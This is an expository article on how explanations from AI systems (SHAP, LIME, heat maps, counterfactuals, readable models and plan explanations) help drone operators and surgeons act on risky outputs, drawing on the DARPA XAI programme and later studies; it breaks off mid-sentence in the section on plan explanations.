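# How explanations from AI systems help people perform tasks with risk

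## What it means for an AI system to explain itself to someone with a task

Explainable AI (XAI) refers to AI systems that give people reasons for what they predict, recommend or do. Engineers have built such systems since the 1970s. Interest revived in the 2010s, when machine learning produced models that worked well but whose behavior developers often could not explain. Some explanations help those developers find faults, and others help a manager justify a decision to shareholders or a regulator. Explanations have a more demanding use when a person has to act on the system's output and a mistake could have serious consequences.

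Suppose a delivery drone leaves its planned route and turns towards a landing site on the edge of town. The remote operator supervising it receives a deviation report, which is a message from an autonomous system stating that it has departed from its plan, and why. According to the message, the headwind is stronger than forecast and the battery would not last to the customer's address. The operator has perhaps half a minute to choose whether to accept the diversion, send the drone back onto its route or take over the controls.

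Suppose a surgeon is deciding whether to operate on an elderly patient. The surgeon consults a decision aid, a program that gives a recommendation or a risk estimate to the person who makes the final choice. It estimates a 30% chance of a serious complication and advises against surgery, listing the patient's kidney function and a recent heart attack as the main reasons. The program has not examined the patient, as the surgeon has, but it draws on the records of thousands of operations that the surgeon never saw.

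The operator and the surgeon both have a task with risk, meaning that its outcome is uncertain and some mistakes do far more harm than others. If the operator accepts a needless diversion, a parcel arrives late, but if she orders a drone with a failing battery back onto its route, it may come down on a road. For the surgeon, the more harmful mistake can be either operating or not operating, since a patient can die as a result of either.

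For someone with a task, an explanation is information about why the system produced a particular output or how it behaves in general. Whether a message works as an explanation depends partly on who reads it. In *Metrics for Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018) go further and argue that an explanation is an interaction, shaped by what the user already knows and wants to do, rather than a property of statements. For example, "Battery at 31%, headwind 12 metres per second" explains the drone's diversion only to an operator who knows how much charge it must keep in reserve.

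### Explaining a decision and explaining a model

The best-known statement of what users want to know comes from DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, which ran a programme on explainable AI (XAI) from 2017 to 2021. Its call for proposals, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (DARPA, 2016), describes an end user who depends on a system's decisions, recommendations or actions and so needs to understand the reasons for them. It gives two examples: an intelligence analyst who must judge why an algorithm has flagged some activity, and a test operator who must decide how to use a new autonomous system on future missions. At a briefing for bidders the next day, also titled *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the programme's manager, Gunning (2016), listed six things this user wants to know: why the system acted as it did, why it didn't do something else, when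 it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error.

The first two questions, which Gunning words as "Why did you do that?" and "Why not something else?", are about a single decision, and an answer to either is a local explanation. The drone's message about the headwind is local, and so is the list of reasons beside the surgical risk estimate. "When do you succeed?" and "When do you fail?" are about the model, and answering them requires a global explanation, which describes how the system behaves in general, including where it is strong and weak. An operator might learn from one that the drone misjudges wind between tall buildings.

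Neither explanation can replace the other. The operator can't learn from the headwind message that the drone's wind estimates are sometimes poor, or from the general warning about tall buildings whether today's estimate came from such a place. Answering "When can I trust you?" requires both, because the operator has to know about the weakness and recognise that it affects this diversion. If a system gives only local explanations, the user has to work out the general pattern from many separate cases, and there may be few to learn from in a task where serious failures are rare.

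DARPA treated the last question, about correcting errors, as optional. Gunning's briefing qualified that goal with "perhaps" and listed correctability under "extra credit" among the measures. That question may be the most important one for the operator with half a minute to act.

The drone case also differs from DARPA's plans in when the system explains itself. In the autonomy problem DARPA set its researchers, the system explained its behaviour in a review after the mission, and the operator used the explanation to decide which future tasks to delegate. The analyst's problem was closer to the surgeon's, because the analyst had a recommendation on the screen and had to decide immediately what to do about it. An explanation that arrives afterwards can be long and the user can question it, but a deviation report in flight has to be short and competes for attention with the drone.

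Researchers since then have kept the division between local and global explanations and added to the list of questions. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 100 user studies and related reviews, and found that the questions now include "what if", "how to" and "what else" alongside "why" and "why not". It also found that writers use explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency more or less interchangeably, so two studies with the same word in the title may have tested different things.

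### Why a record of the reasoning was not enough

Programs could explain their actions long before DARPA asked for such explanations. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections and antibiotics, stored its knowledge as if-then rules. It recorded the rules it applied to a patient and could translate them into readable English. Explanations from this kind of system were accurate because they came directly from the rules it had used.

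*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (Mueller, Hoffman and colleagues, 2019), a long review for the DARPA programme, describes why users still found such explanations inadequate. One of MYCIN's rules stated that if a patient has an infection and lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, the infection may be fungal. MYCIN could print the rule but could not justify it, because nothing in the program represented how living in the valley leads to an infection. A physician who doubted the rule therefore had no reasoning to check. XPLAIN, a later program that advised on drug therapy, had a related problem. When it asked for a patient's blood calcium and the physician asked why, it could reply that its goal was to begin therapy, that one step was to check sensitivities, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. The reply shows where the question fits in the program's plan, which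 may not be what the physician wanted to know.

By 1988, the researchers Johanna Moore and William Swartout were calling the assumption behind such replies the "recap as explanation" myth. They also reported a ranking of 15 abilities that physicians might want from a diagnostic program. The ability to explain its decisions to physicians came first, and never making an incorrect diagnosis came fourteenth. Physicians probably expected some errors from any adviser and wanted to be able to catch them.

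Poor explanations were one reason hospitals didn't use MYCIN, but there were also problems that better explanations would not have fixed. Mueller and colleagues note that hospitals had no patient databases for MYCIN to read, clinics had no terminals, and a consultation took 20 minutes.

Machine learning then made explanation harder, because a neural network has no list of if-then rules to translate. Researchers have to construct an explanation by some other method. Mueller and colleagues worried that the new work was repeating the old approach of trying to make a system's inner workings clear, but with systems that were much harder to explain. If physicians had rejected an accurate account of a system's inner workings in 1980, an approximate account of a network's workings could hardly count as a success unless it helped the user.

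### From explanation to reliance, step by step

DARPA assigned one team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and two partners, to study the psychology of explanation. William Clancey, in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Research*, lists its core members as Robert Hoffman, Gary Klein, Shane Mueller and himself. Clancey had long worked on the problem, and his 1979 dissertation analysed the limits of the early medical explanations. The team drew a diagram of what has to happen between a system explaining itself and a user making proper use of it. Gunning and Aha print the diagram in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (2019), along with its five categories of measurement: goodness, satisfaction, understanding, performance and reliance.

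The user first receives a recommendation or decision together with an explanation. Researchers can assess the explanation itself by its goodness and by users' satisfaction with it. To assess goodness, independent judges evaluate the explanation on its own, using a checklist of qualities such as clarity and precision. Hoffman and colleagues insist that these judges should not be the people who built the system. To assess satisfaction, users who have worked with the system rate whether they feel they understand it, whether the explanation has enough detail, and whether the explanation is useful for their goals. An explanation can do well on the checklist and still leave users unsatisfied because they needed something else.

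In the team's own trial of its satisfaction scale, only eight students and junior researchers rated explanations of everyday technology such as cruise control. The team had added irrelevant details and false statements to some of the explanations. The good explanations averaged 42.75 and the altered ones 30, a large gap that fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance.

A judge with a checklist and a user with a rating form both see the message but not the model. If a faulty sensor made the drone turn and the software wrote a fluent message attributing the turn to headwinds, the message could still score well on both goodness and satisfaction. Neither score measures faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output. The IHMC diagram has no separate box for it.

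Next, the explanation revises the user's mental model, which is their picture of how the system works and when it will succeed or fail. Users already have some mental model from training or guesswork. To test understanding, researchers have to draw this model out, and Hoffman and colleagues list about a dozen ways to do it. In a prediction task, the user predicts what the system will do in new cases. For example, an experimenter might ask the drone operator whether the drone would have diverted in the same wind with a fuller battery, and why. Other methods have the user draw a diagram, explain to the experimenter how the system works, or find the mistakes in a flawed explanation.

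Scoring a user's mental model can be quite mechanical. The team broke an expert's account of cruise control into ten concepts, seven relations and six propositions. The share of these that appears in a user's account roughly measures how complete that user's model is.

Researchers need such tests because people are poor judges of their own understanding. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that users rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental model. Hoffman and colleagues point out that an explanation with too much detail, or one that leaves no room for questions, can dampen the user's curiosity and reinforce a mistaken mental model.

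The mental model then affects how well the user and the system perform the task together. The programme's documents are inconsistent about whether this effect is always an improvement. An earlier version of the diagram, in Gunning's progress report *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2017), ends in a box marked "Better Performance". In the 2019 version, the box has the neutral name "User-System Task Performance", but the arrow leading to it still reads "improves". In their text, however, Gunning and Aha allow that the system's recommendations and the user's mental model may raise or lower performance.

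To find out which, the programme asked its research teams to compare four conditions. In three, users worked with the explainable system, which gave full, partial or no explanations. In the fourth, they worked with a standard system that could not explain itself. Comparing the explainable system with and without its explanations isolates their effect. Comparing it with the standard system also captures any difference in accuracy between the two models.

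"Performance" also has more than one meaning in this literature. In Gunning's 2016 framework, it covers both whether the explanation improves the user's decisions and how well the user does on artificial tasks that researchers set to diagnose understanding. Hoffman and colleagues likewise count the user's success at predicting the AI's output as one aspect of performance. Only good judgment about whether a drone should divert keeps it off roads, and an operator could become excellent at predicting when it will divert without getting any better at that judgment.

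Trust and reliance come last. A user may start out trusting or mistrusting the system without good reason. In the diagram, understanding and experience replace this initial attitude with appropriate trust and reliance, which in turn enable appropriate use. Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so a high trust score alone doesn't show that users rely on the system appropriately. Hoffman and colleagues expect a competent user to trust a system for some tasks while mistrusting it for others. They found that existing questionnaires treat trust as a fixed state to measure once, at the end of an experiment, and recommended measuring it repeatedly during the work. Because questionnaires record only attitudes, researchers can measure reliance itself by counting how often users accept and reject the system's advice.

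People can also come to trust a system more without understanding it any better. Mueller and colleagues give the example of a system that presents itself as the product of the best physicians in the country. That claim may persuade a surgeon to adopt the system, but it doesn't help her tell which patients the system gets wrong.

In the diagram, reliance grows out of what the user has understood and experienced. But in a single decision, reliance comes before the result, since the surgeon accepts or rejects the advice and that choice partly determines how well the patient does. The diagram therefore makes most sense as an account of repeated use, in which the outcome of one case affects how much the surgeon relies on the program in later ones.

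### What the programme concluded

*DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reviews the programme's results at its close. Its four authors include Gunning's successor and the programme's evaluator. Eleven teams built explainable systems, including one at the Palo Alto Research Center whose COGLE project explained the flights of simulated drones. The teams ran user studies with about 12,700 participants. A researcher guided some 1,900 of them through the experiment, and the other 10,800 worked alone, for instance on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Samples that large can reveal modest effects, but they are less informative about surgeons and remote operators, who have years of training and a good deal to lose.

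The retrospective's main conclusion is that XAI has no universal solution, because different users need different explanations, much as a doctor would explain the same diagnosis differently to a colleague, a patient and a medical review board. Gunning and colleagues thought that systems able to adjust their explanations to the user were still well beyond the state of the art.

DARPA had originally wanted all the teams in the programme to test their systems on a common set of problems, but the evaluators decided that they would learn more from a variety of tasks. Instead, they scored each user study on how soundly it was designed. That probably made the individual studies better, but it meant that different kinds of explanation weren't compared directly.

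A second disappointment matters more to people who design explanations. DARPA had asked the IHMC team for a computational model of explanation, a program that would predict how effective a given explanation would be. The model was due after 24 months and the finished software by the end of the program. Gunning and colleagues report that this proved "a bridge too far". The team instead produced descriptive models, including the diagram, which name the steps and suggest what to measure at each. These models cannot predict whether a particular message will help a particular operator. That has to be tested by experiment, and the retrospective still calls user studies the gold standard.

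Gunning and colleagues found evidence that explainability can improve a model's performance, contrary to the programme's starting assumption that the most accurate models would be the hardest to explain. Training a system to produce explanations gives it extra information to learn from, which can make its predictions more accurate. This finding does not establish whether people who read the explanations make better decisions.

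Hoffman and colleagues at IHMC present the links in their diagram as hypotheses. They write that a central one, that good performance is also a sign of a good mental model, is "not to be taken for granted". Research by Dianne Berry and Donald Broadbent in the 1980s supports this caution, since people could run a simulated industrial process well with a limited or even wrong understanding of it. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) cites studies in which a sound mental model helped users perform and others that point the opposite way, but it concludes that good mental models and good performance are correlated overall. It also cites an experiment where the order in which users saw the system's correct and mistaken outputs affected their mental models and performance more than the explanations did. *Beyond Satisfaction* relays the argument that neither users' ratings nor tests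 of their mental models predict well whether an explanation will help a human-AI team, and that researchers should measure the team's performance directly.

A team at MIT Lincoln Laboratory reviewed 18,254 papers on XAI and found that only 126 of them, or 0.7%, had validated their methods with people. The team had expected 30 or 40%. Each arrow in the diagram therefore remains open to question. A clearer message may not give the drone operator a more accurate picture of the drone, that picture may not lead her to better choices when a diversion comes, and a run of such choices may not teach her when to rely on the drone.

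## How explanations of a prediction are produced

To explain a machine-learning model's risk estimate, developers can either run a separate procedure on the finished model, which produces a post-hoc explanation, or build a model simple enough for people to read. Both approaches explain predictions, such as one patient's risk. Explaining a plan, such as a drone's route, requires other methods because a plan is a chain of choices.

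### Sharing the credit among the inputs

Feature attribution assigns each input a share of the credit for a prediction. For a patient, it shows which facts moved the estimate and by how much. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a common method for tables of clinical data. SHAP is based on a result from game theory by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who worked out how to divide a team's winnings fairly when the members' contributions depend on one another. SHAP treats the patient's characteristics as the team and the change in the prediction as the winnings.

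Take an invented surgical model with only two inputs, advanced age and kidney failure:

| Patient has | Estimated risk of a serious complication |
|---|---|
| Neither | 5% |
| Advanced age only | 8% |
| Kidney failure only | 11% |
| Both | 20% |

A patient with both has a risk 15 points above the baseline. The share of each factor *i* is its Shapley value:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

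*F* is the set of all factors, *S* is any group of them that leaves out *i*, and *f(S)* is the estimate for a patient with only the factors in *S*. The bracket holds the rise in risk when factor *i* joins the group. The fraction in front weights the groups so that every order in which the factors could join counts equally. With two factors there are two orders, and each bracket gets a weight of one half:

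$$\phi_{\text{age}}=\tfrac12(8-5)+\tfrac12(20-11)=6$$

$$\phi_{\text{kidney}}=\tfrac12(11-5)+\tfrac12(20-8)=9$$

The surgeon sees a bar chart that starts at 5%, adds 6 points for age and 9 for kidney failure, and ends at 20%. Lundberg and Lee call it local accuracy when the starting value and the shares add up exactly to the prediction. They showed that Shapley values are the only additive shares that have this property and two others. An absent factor gets a share of zero, and a factor's share doesn't fall if the model changes so that the factor contributes at least as much as before in every combination of the other factors.

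Age alone adds 3 points and kidney failure alone adds 6. The other 6 points are added only when a patient has both. SHAP splits those 6 points equally between the two factors, so the surgeon can't see from the chart that they come from the combination.

The 9 points describe how the model's estimate depends on the entry for kidney failure in the record, so they also don't show whether treating the kidneys would make the operation safer. Kidney failure may be a sign of long-standing damage to the blood vessels, which treatment before surgery would not undo. Even the model's estimate would fall by 12 points rather than 9 without the kidney failure, from 20% to 8%. The bars also don't show whether the model is right. The calculation uses only the model's estimates, so the shares would still be 6 and 9 if only 10% of such patients in fact had a complication.

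Clinicians can easily read more into a SHAP chart than it shows. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 15 German clinicians, mostly cardiologists, about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. One cardiologist said that the SHAP chart would inform medication doses and prompt checks for anaemia. The checks are sensible, but SHAP doesn't estimate what effect a dose would have.

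Real models raise two difficulties that the invented one avoids. First, two factors need only four estimates, but thirty would need more than a billion, so SHAP software usually works from a random sample of the groups of factors. Second, most models can't run with a factor missing, so the software has to put something in its place. It commonly uses values from other patients, as if the factors were unrelated, and may then run the model on combinations that almost never occur, such as a 90-year-old with the lungs of a 20-year-old.

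LIME, an older method, reaches its shares by a different route. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the case in question and make thousands of variants of it by switching off random features. They run the model on each variant, give more weight to the variants closest to the original, and fit a simple linear formula to the results. In symbols, LIME looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

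$$L(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$$

where *L* measures how badly *g* matches the original model *f* near the case *x*, the weights *π* define "near", and *Ω* is a penalty for complexity. The user gets a short list. In the paper's illustration, a model diagnoses flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the diagnosis and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

LIME fails when the model's predictions curve sharply near the case, because no straight-line formula fits them. Its result also depends on which variants count as near. If almost all the weight goes to the variants with one factor removed, LIME gives the invented patient 9 points for age and 12 for kidney failure, which are the drops in risk from removing one factor while the other stays. SHAP's 6 and 9 are averages over both orders of the two factors. All four numbers are correct, but a surgeon who saw both charts without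 knowing this would reasonably conclude that one of them was wrong.

### Heat maps on images

An image has far too many pixels for a list, so attribution methods colour the image instead. The simplest method computes how much the score for a class, such as "tumour", would change if each pixel changed slightly. The resulting maps are speckled. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suspected that much of the speckle came from meaningless small-scale fluctuations in the network. They added random noise to copies of the image, computed a map *M* for each copy and averaged the maps:

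$$\hat M_c(x)=\frac1n\sum_{1}^{n}M_c\big(x+\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)\big)$$

Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10 to 20% of the image's brightness range, and using more than 50 copies made little further difference. They compared the maps by eye, and nobody knows what the correct map would be. They allowed that the speckle might be a true picture of how the network works. According to *AdaptGrad* (2024), some of what remains after smoothing comes from SmoothGrad itself, because the added noise pushes some pixels to values that no image can have.

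Grad-CAM gives up fine detail to find the region that favours a particular class. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, work with the last layer of the network that still keeps track of position. By then the network has reduced the image to a stack of small grids, and each grid responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM computes how strongly each grid *A* affects the score *y* for class *c*, adds up the grids using those effects as weights, and sets negative values to zero:

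$$\alpha_k^c=\frac1Z\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k^cA^k\Big)$$

*Z* is the number of cells in a grid. In the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues tested, the result was a map of 14 by 14 cells, which software enlarges and overlays on the picture in colour. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the map highlights the cat when the class is "cat" and the dog when the class is "dog".

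A heat map shows which part of an image mattered to a prediction, but not what about that part mattered. Selvaraju and colleagues note that their map locates the cat without showing why the network chose "tiger cat". Some maps are even less informative. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes two attention maps for one photograph of a dog, one as evidence for a Siberian husky and the other for a transverse flute, and they look almost the same.

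A heat map can be useful even when it highlights an irrelevant part of an image. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays that researchers found was relying on the word "portable", which identifies the type of machine, not the state of the patient's lungs. A bright patch over that label would give a radiologist good reason to distrust the prediction. Lopes, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025) report in *Unveiling the Algorithm* that robotic platforms also increasingly lay heat maps over the live video during keyhole operations.

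### Similar cases and smallest changes

Surgeons often reason from patients they remember, and software can use a hospital's records in much the same way. Lopes and colleagues describe systems that measure how similar each past patient's data is to the current patient's, then show the surgeon the most similar patients and their outcomes.

For the invented patient with a 20% risk, the screen might show the ten most similar past cases, two of which ended in a serious complication. This is weak support for the estimate, because two out of ten is compatible with a true risk anywhere from about 3% to 56%. The choice of cases also depends on how the software measures similarity. If the measure ignores frailty, it can match a frail patient with robust ones. The cases explain the estimate only if the model itself predicts by comparing patients. In many systems the search for similar cases is separate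 from the risk model, so the ten cases may have played no part in the estimate.

A counterfactual explanation states what change in the inputs would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed such explanations for people subject to automated decisions, such as an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. If the surgical program advises against operating when the estimated risk is 15% or more, the explanation might read: "Without kidney failure, this patient's estimated risk would be 8%, and the program would not have advised against surgery."

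To find such a statement, software searches for the smallest change that flips the output:

$$\min_{x'}\;d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')\neq f(x)$$

Here *x* is the real patient, *x′* the altered one, *f* the program's recommendation and *d* the distance between the two patients. Wachter and colleagues solve a version in which the model has to reach a target score *y′*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2+d(x,x')$$

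Raising *λ* forces the search towards the target, and the distance term keeps the altered patient close to the real one. The distance is the sum of the changes in each input, each divided by how much that input typically varies between people. Measuring distance this way tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short.

The counterfactuals that a search returns depend heavily on its distance measure. When Wachter and colleagues used a cruder measure on law-school applicants, the search returned grade averages of 8.4 and minus 1.6. Even a sensible measure can return a counterfactual that nobody can act on. For example, removing the invented patient's advanced age would also flip the recommendation, by lowering the risk to 11%. Wachter and colleagues therefore suggest showing several counterfactuals, but some clinicians in the study by Haas and colleagues misread the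 alternatives as steps to take one after another.

Users can also mistake counterfactuals for treatment plans. In one example, Wachter and colleagues give the insulin level at which a woman's diabetes risk score would drop to 0.51. The search treats her insulin level as something that can change while her weight and blood sugar stay the same. Wachter and colleagues accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need explanations from an accurate causal model, which their method does not use.

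### Models that people can read

The invented risk model is small enough to print as a decision tree. The tree first checks for kidney failure and then for advanced age, and each of its four branches ends in one of the risks in the table. A surgeon reading it can see that kidney failure adds 6 points for younger patients and 12 for older ones, which the SHAP chart did not show. The tree is both a local and a global explanation, because it shows the whole model, including the branch that applies to each patient.

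A rule list is a tree with a single trunk. Rudin gives one that an algorithm called CORELS learned from criminal records in Florida. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if he is a man aged 18 to 20, or if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. CORELS chooses the list that minimises

$$\text{share of cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

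With *λ* set to 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Another readable form, familiar to doctors, is the scoring system, in which each risk factor is worth a few points and the total corresponds to a risk.

These models become harder to read as they grow. *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (2024) points out that they count as interpretable only if they are small enough, and a tree with 200 conditions is hardly an explanation. Finding the best short model is also a hard computational problem, although CORELS solved the Florida case in under a minute. A readable model can also be wrong. The surgeon can see that the tree gives 20%, but needs data on patient outcomes to check whether that figure is accurate.

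### Faithful explanations and convincing ones

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation sounds to the user, whether or not it is faithful to what produced the output. A faithful explanation can still be unconvincing. A surgeon can judge plausibility by reading the explanation, but judging faithfulness requires testing the model, for instance by altering an input that the explanation ranks highly and checking whether the prediction changes.

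Explanations can be plausible without being faithful to the model. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) cites experiments by Adebayo and colleagues in which explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. An untrained network has not learned to recognise tumours, so if a saliency map for it neatly outlines one, the outline comes from the edges in the image.

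An explanation that describes a model accurately but seems unreasonable to people is often more useful than a convincing one. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, almost all of them about atheism. These words have nothing to do with religious argument, so the explanation showed that the model would fail elsewhere. Developers who keep only the explanation methods that users find convincing would lose such warnings. Smilkov and colleagues took some of this risk when they preferred maps whose highlights stayed on the object. If a network recognises gazelles by the grass around them, an accurate map should highlight the grass.

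An explanation can match every prediction a model makes and still be unfaithful to how the model makes them. COMPAS is a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model that imitated it and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that race correlates with age and criminal history, so the imitation could use race to reproduce scores that COMPAS may have computed without it.

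Users' approval of an explanation mostly reflects how plausible they find it. Of the 15 clinicians who spoke to Haas and colleagues, 12 ranked SHAP above counterfactuals and a rule-based format, and 10 remarked that it agreed with their own reasoning. One had expected NT-proBNP, a blood marker of heart strain, to matter most, and in the SHAP chart it did. Such agreement rules out the most absurd explanations, but the model had learned from only 118 patients, and Haas and colleagues consider it unfit for clinical use. Language models widen the gap between convincing and faithful explanations because they can write fluent reasons for almost any answer.

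### When one prediction gets several explanations

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) shows that repeated SHAP runs on the same prediction often give different explanations. Even when a model refuses a loan with high confidence, repeated runs for the same applicant can put different factors at the top. The results vary because SHAP uses random sampling to keep the amount of computation practical. LIME is usually less consistent still. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, found it 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent across repeated runs than SHAP, and *Explainable artificial intelligence in anesthesiology prediction models* argues that this instability limits LIME's use in high-stakes clinical decisions.

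Patel's main experiment compared giving a model a person's exact age with giving it an age band, a choice that clinicians never see. Switching to bands changed the predicted class for at most 5.8% of people. But for 45 to 94% of people, depending on the set-up, the SHAP values changed substantially while the predicted class stayed the same. A surgeon could therefore see a shorter bar for age because an engineer had grouped the ages into bands.

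Retraining the model causes further changes, especially when inputs overlap. For example, two blood tests of kidney function carry much the same information, so one version of a model may rely on the first and the next version on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs correlate, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. In one of its experiments, which trained 50 models on the same data with different random settings, 23% of the pairs of inputs had no stable order. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) likewise finds that models can make the same predictions but have different attributions. Each explanation may be faithful to its own model, but a surgeon who takes the ranking as a fact about the patient could be misled.

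Agreement between explanation methods varies widely. *Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared the rankings from SHAP, LIME and a third method, and found that no two had a correlation above 0.11, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. *Interpretable EOG-based gaze classification using tree-based models*, which used recordings of eye movements, found correlations between SHAP and LIME of 0.72 to 0.83 for three models that combine many trees, but 0.24 for a single decision tree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the methods computing different quantities, as they did for the invented patient. It advises researchers to check that two methods explain the same output, with the same features and baseline, before treating a disagreement as a fault in either.

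Explanations seem to become less consistent when the outcome is rare, as the harmful outcome often is in tasks with risk. *Cross-Model Explainability Consistency in Hepatitis C Stage Classification* reports a 2025 study by Rai and colleagues on British lung-cancer records, in which both SHAP and LIME became less consistent as cancer cases became rarer in the data. Noise can also make explanations less stable. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a drop in stability of up to 53% after researchers added 10% noise to scans. Averaging many runs reduces the variation from sampling, but it can't determine which of two blood tests with overlapping information should get credit for the prediction.

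### The case for using only readable models

Rudin concludes that people who make high-stakes decisions should use readable models instead of black-box models with post-hoc explanations. Her central argument is that such explanations "must be wrong". A completely faithful explanation would be identical to the model, so nobody would need the model. If an explanation matches the model 90% of the time, the user doesn't know when it is in the other 10%. Later critics agree. *Data over dialogue* (2025) describes explanations as another layer of uncertainty on top of the prediction, and *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) holds that a separate mechanism produces them with "no formal connection to the original model".

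That last claim goes too far for attribution methods. The 6 and 9 points in the surgical example come directly from the model's own estimates and add up exactly. They are a correct summary that leaves out the joint effect, so Rudin's suggested term, "summaries of predictions", describes them better than "wrong" does. Her objection is stronger against simple models that imitate a black box, as in the COMPAS case.

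Hatherley and colleagues reply that an explanation can help without reproducing the model's reasoning. Doctors rely on colleagues whose stated reasons don't match how they reached their conclusions, and scientists learn from models they know are false. Hatherley and colleagues cite one experiment in which explanations helped users predict how a model's output would change with its inputs, and another in which radiologists using an AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the same AI also provided heat maps.

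The radiology result is stronger evidence because it measures performance on the task. The cause of the gain is less clear. Hatherley and colleagues quote the finding that experts with explanations overruled wrong predictions more often, whereas Haas and colleagues describe a radiology experiment in which heat maps raised accuracy but readers overruled wrong outputs less often. Neither account includes a readable model for comparison, so neither answers Rudin's argument. The comparison with human colleagues is also weakened because a doctor can question a colleague. Hatherley and colleagues concede that insincere reasons are poor guides to action. If a manager blames the budget for a refusal that has another cause, finding the money won't change the decision. Similarly, if a chart attributes a score to kidney function when the type of scanner produced it, improving kidney function won't lower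 the score.

Rudin calls the supposed trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as age or blood pressure. The three-rule list from Florida predicted arrests about as well as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Evidence from cardiac surgery strongly supports her view. *Better Discrimination, Unchanged Practice* (Magouliotis, Sicouri and colleagues, 2026) reviews a comparison in more than 220,000 patients. Given one patient who died and one who survived, complex models assigned the higher risk to the patient who died about 83% of the time. The figure was 82% for EuroSCORE II, an established score that uses a regression formula. The complex models' predicted risks were no closer to the actual death rates. They showed an advantage in a calculation of clinical benefit, which the researchers judged modest.

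Magouliotis and colleagues accept that complex models have a clearer advantage on scans and electrocardiograms. Rudin thinks that developers can make image networks somewhat readable without losing accuracy, but acknowledges that building readable models requires expertise that many organisations lack.

Readable models are also better for people who know something that isn't in the database. COMPAS doesn't account for the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects many judges don't know this. A surgeon who has watched a patient struggle to cross the room needs to know whether the risk estimate already includes frailty. A points score shows this at a glance. A SHAP chart could too if it listed every input, but many show only the top few.

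Hatherley and colleagues and Rudin disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Hatherley and colleagues defend post-hoc explanations as one tool among several and don't claim that they are better than a readable model of equal accuracy. Rudin proposes that nobody should deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Rudin's weaker proposal is to require sellers of black boxes to report how accurate the readable alternative is. For a surgical risk estimate based on a dozen entries in a patient's chart, the evidence favours starting with a readable score and requiring the seller of any more complex model to show what it adds. For a scan, there may be no readable model, and the case for a heat map then depends on the results of trials with the clinicians who would use it.

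## How explanations of a plan, or of a departure from it, are produced

A step in a plan, such as a turn in a drone's route, can look wrong by itself but be right because of what comes later. The reasons for the step are the goal, constraints such as a minimum battery reserve, and events expected later in the flight. SHAP could show the remote operator that wind and battery level contributed most to a left turn, but not that the turn leads to a landing site, because the landing is not one of the inputs.

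A planner is a program that takes a description of the situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for an efficient sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021) showed 15 participants plans from three scenarios to find out what people ask about them. The participants asked 168 questions, 157 of which began with "why". About 90% of all the questions compared something in the plan with an alternative. Participants most often asked why the plan included a certain action at all (75 questions). In another 35 questions, they asked why it used one action rather than another at some point. These questions call for a contrastive explanation, which tells the user why the system did one thing rather than another that the user expected.

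### Planning again with the user's alternative

To answer "Why A rather than B?", software can add B to the planning problem as a constraint, run the planner again and compare the two plans. Krarup and colleagues write Π for the original problem, φ for the user's constraint and Π × φ for the restricted problem, whose every solution is a plan for Π that also satisfies φ. If the planner always finds the cheapest plan, the two plans are

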